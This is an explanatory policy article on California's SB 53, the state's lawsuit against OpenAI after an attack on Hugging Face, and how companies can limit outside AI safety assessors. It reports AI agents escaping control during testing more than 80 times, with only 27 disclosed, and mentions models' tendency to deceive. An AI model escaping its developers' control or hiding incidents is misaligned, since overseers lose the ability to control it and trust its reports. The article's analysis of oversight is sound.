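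The Midas Project had made a similar accusation in February over GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI rated "High" for cybersecurity. The group argued that this rating required safeguards against misaligned behaviour. Fortune reported that OpenAI called its own wording "ambiguous" and said the safeguards applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which presents the Midas Project's side, reports that OpenAI also said it had no robust way to measure that ability. No outside body could settle the disagreement before the release, so OpenAI followed its own reading.

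The state has not publicly fined OpenAI over either accusation. Three violations of SB 53 could cost the company at most $3 million. Gallagher puts OpenAI's value at $730 billion, so a $1 million fine would matter to it about as much as a one-dollar fine would to someone worth $730,000, and the publicity would probably hurt the company more.

### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. The caption of the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* lists the Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, but not SB 53. The state alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous without adequate monitoring, misled the public about its safeguards and did not follow its own internal policies. Press accounts of the suit do not mention the missing risk tiers.

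The older laws may suit the state better because they allow a judge to order changes, whereas SB 53's penalty section provides only for fines. Bonta wants OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and give up any profits from them. He also wants penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). That amount is much smaller than SB 53's $1 million, but misleading statements to millions of users could count as many violations.

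The state investigated before it sued, and subpoenaed OpenAI on 30 September. According to the complaint, OpenAI then admitted that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, though it had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents. The state also alleges that OpenAI supplied little else beyond public material and redacted messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents. So an official with legal powers got a more complete count than the public had, but still depended on the company for the details.

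OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said that the suit singled out OpenAI for a problem every major AI laboratory has found. He said the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and dealt constructively with Bonta's office, Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reported. The court has not yet ruled on the allegations. (Bonta already has some authority over OpenAI's safety arrangements through the 2025 memorandum on its restructuring.)

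### How a company can limit its assessors

An outside assessor doesn't report to the chief executive but usually needs her permission to see anything. She can limit the assessor to a week with the finished model, without access to its written reasoning or earlier versions. She can also leave her reviewers' biggest concern out of the contract. If they are most worried about the chatbot's risks to teenagers, for example, an assessor hired only to test whether it gives medical advice won't find out about those risks.

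Confidentiality can shape what the public learns from an assessment. To its credit, METR disclosed in its August 2025 report on GPT-5 that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had required review and approval of the text, because OpenAI had shared sensitive information for the evaluation. OpenAI had good reason to check for secrets, but readers can't tell what, if anything, METR left out to get approval.

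Payment is a more familiar threat to an evaluator's independence. In 2000, Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million from auditing the energy company Enron and about $27 million from other work for it. Enron collapsed the next year, after years of misleading accounts. METR has said that it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access and computing credits. Refusing payment removes one pressure, but an evaluator that depends on a company for access still has a reason to stay on good terms with it.

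An experiment in India suggests how much payment matters. In Gujarat, industrial plants normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, describes an experiment run with the regulator that changed this for a random group of plants. These plants were randomly assigned auditors, who drew a fixed fee from a central pool and knew that someone might repeat their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely than the ordinary ones to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants then cut their pollution. A state that requires AI audits could easily copy the random assignment and the central pool, although a model's tendency to deceive is harder to measure than smoke.

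Researchers can also test public models without a contract, which leaves them in control of what they publish. However, the developer's terms of service may forbid the tests, and the developer can close their accounts. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes that companies promise not to sue or suspend people who do such research in good faith. Such a promise wouldn't have helped anyone examine OpenAI's unreleased agents, which outsiders could study only through the damage they caused. Studying that damage has still been useful. According to Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, a commentary by advocates for whistleblowers, OpenAI kept at least one incident quiet for weeks until outside investigators found it.

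The laboratories have promised assessors more than the law requires. In September 2026, Sam Altman called "employee-like access" for independent evaluators "a great idea", and Greg Brockman later signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies committed to working with an outside auditor or evaluator. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", which suggests that nobody can enforce it. OpenAI's enforceable framework states only that the company "may" seek outside input. In November, OpenAI brought METR and three other groups on site, but under its own agreements with them.

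There may also be too few qualified auditors. The Institute for Security and Technology, commenting on OpenAI's policy proposals, noted that third-party audits depend on evaluation methods and certified assessors that do not yet exist. Illinois has given companies until 2028, which may not be long enough to train the assessors.

### Secrets, security flaws and paperwork

AI companies object that disclosure can give away trade secrets. xAI sued to block a different California law, AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. It argued that the law violated the US Constitution by taking the company's trade secrets and forcing it to speak. Sokhansanj notes that companies could use the same arguments against future transparency laws, but also that OpenAI and Anthropic published their summaries instead of suing. A court refused to suspend the law, and xAI's appeal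 was still pending in July 2026, according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026).

Security is a better reason for withholding details. If a developer explained exactly how its agents had escaped, and other companies had not yet fixed the same weakness, the explanation would give attackers instructions. SB 53 therefore lets companies redact documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. As far as is safe, they must describe what kind of material they removed and why, and they must keep the full version for five years. A leader could abuse this to hide an embarrassing finding, but the company would still have the original if an investigator asked for it.

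Compliance with a safety law can also become paperwork. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law, while its more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy remained voluntary. Gallagher calls the legal document significantly thinner, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. An auditor who checked Anthropic against that document would probably find that the company had complied. Still, if any sentence in a safety framework could lead to a fine, a company's lawyers would remove the ambitious commitments, so companies may make them only in voluntary documents.

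Lawmakers could prevent this by setting minimum standards. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, has argued that the technology changes too quickly for that and that technologists should lead. Gallagher accepts that legislators shouldn't write the technical rules, but points to American accounting, where an expert non-profit writes the standards and a federal regulator oversees the non-profit. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark have proposed a similar system for AI, in which competing private bodies would develop the methods under government licence. Either arrangement would prevent a chief executive from changing the rules a month before launch. The private bodies would still need protection from the companies they regulate, particularly if those companies could choose the most lenient body.

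### Whether any of this has stopped an override

There is no public case in which one of these laws made a leader give up an override. SB 53 is less than a year old, and the laws in New York and Illinois have not taken effect. Successes would also be hard to see. A chief executive who dropped a plan because a lawyer mentioned the framework would have no reason to announce it. California keeps employees' reports out of public records, and the state's first annual summaries, which will be anonymous and aggregated, are not due until January 2027.

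The nearest candidate is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI decided not to release in the same month that California announced its investigation. The investigation may have made the company more cautious, but the attack on Hugging Face or the model's test results may have done so too. SB 53 was already in force when OpenAI's executives answered two worried employees by citing the release schedule, and the law did not lead them to stop the tests. If Bonta's suit forces OpenAI to hand over documents, the company's internal messages from that spring could show whether anyone there raised the law before the tests went ahead.
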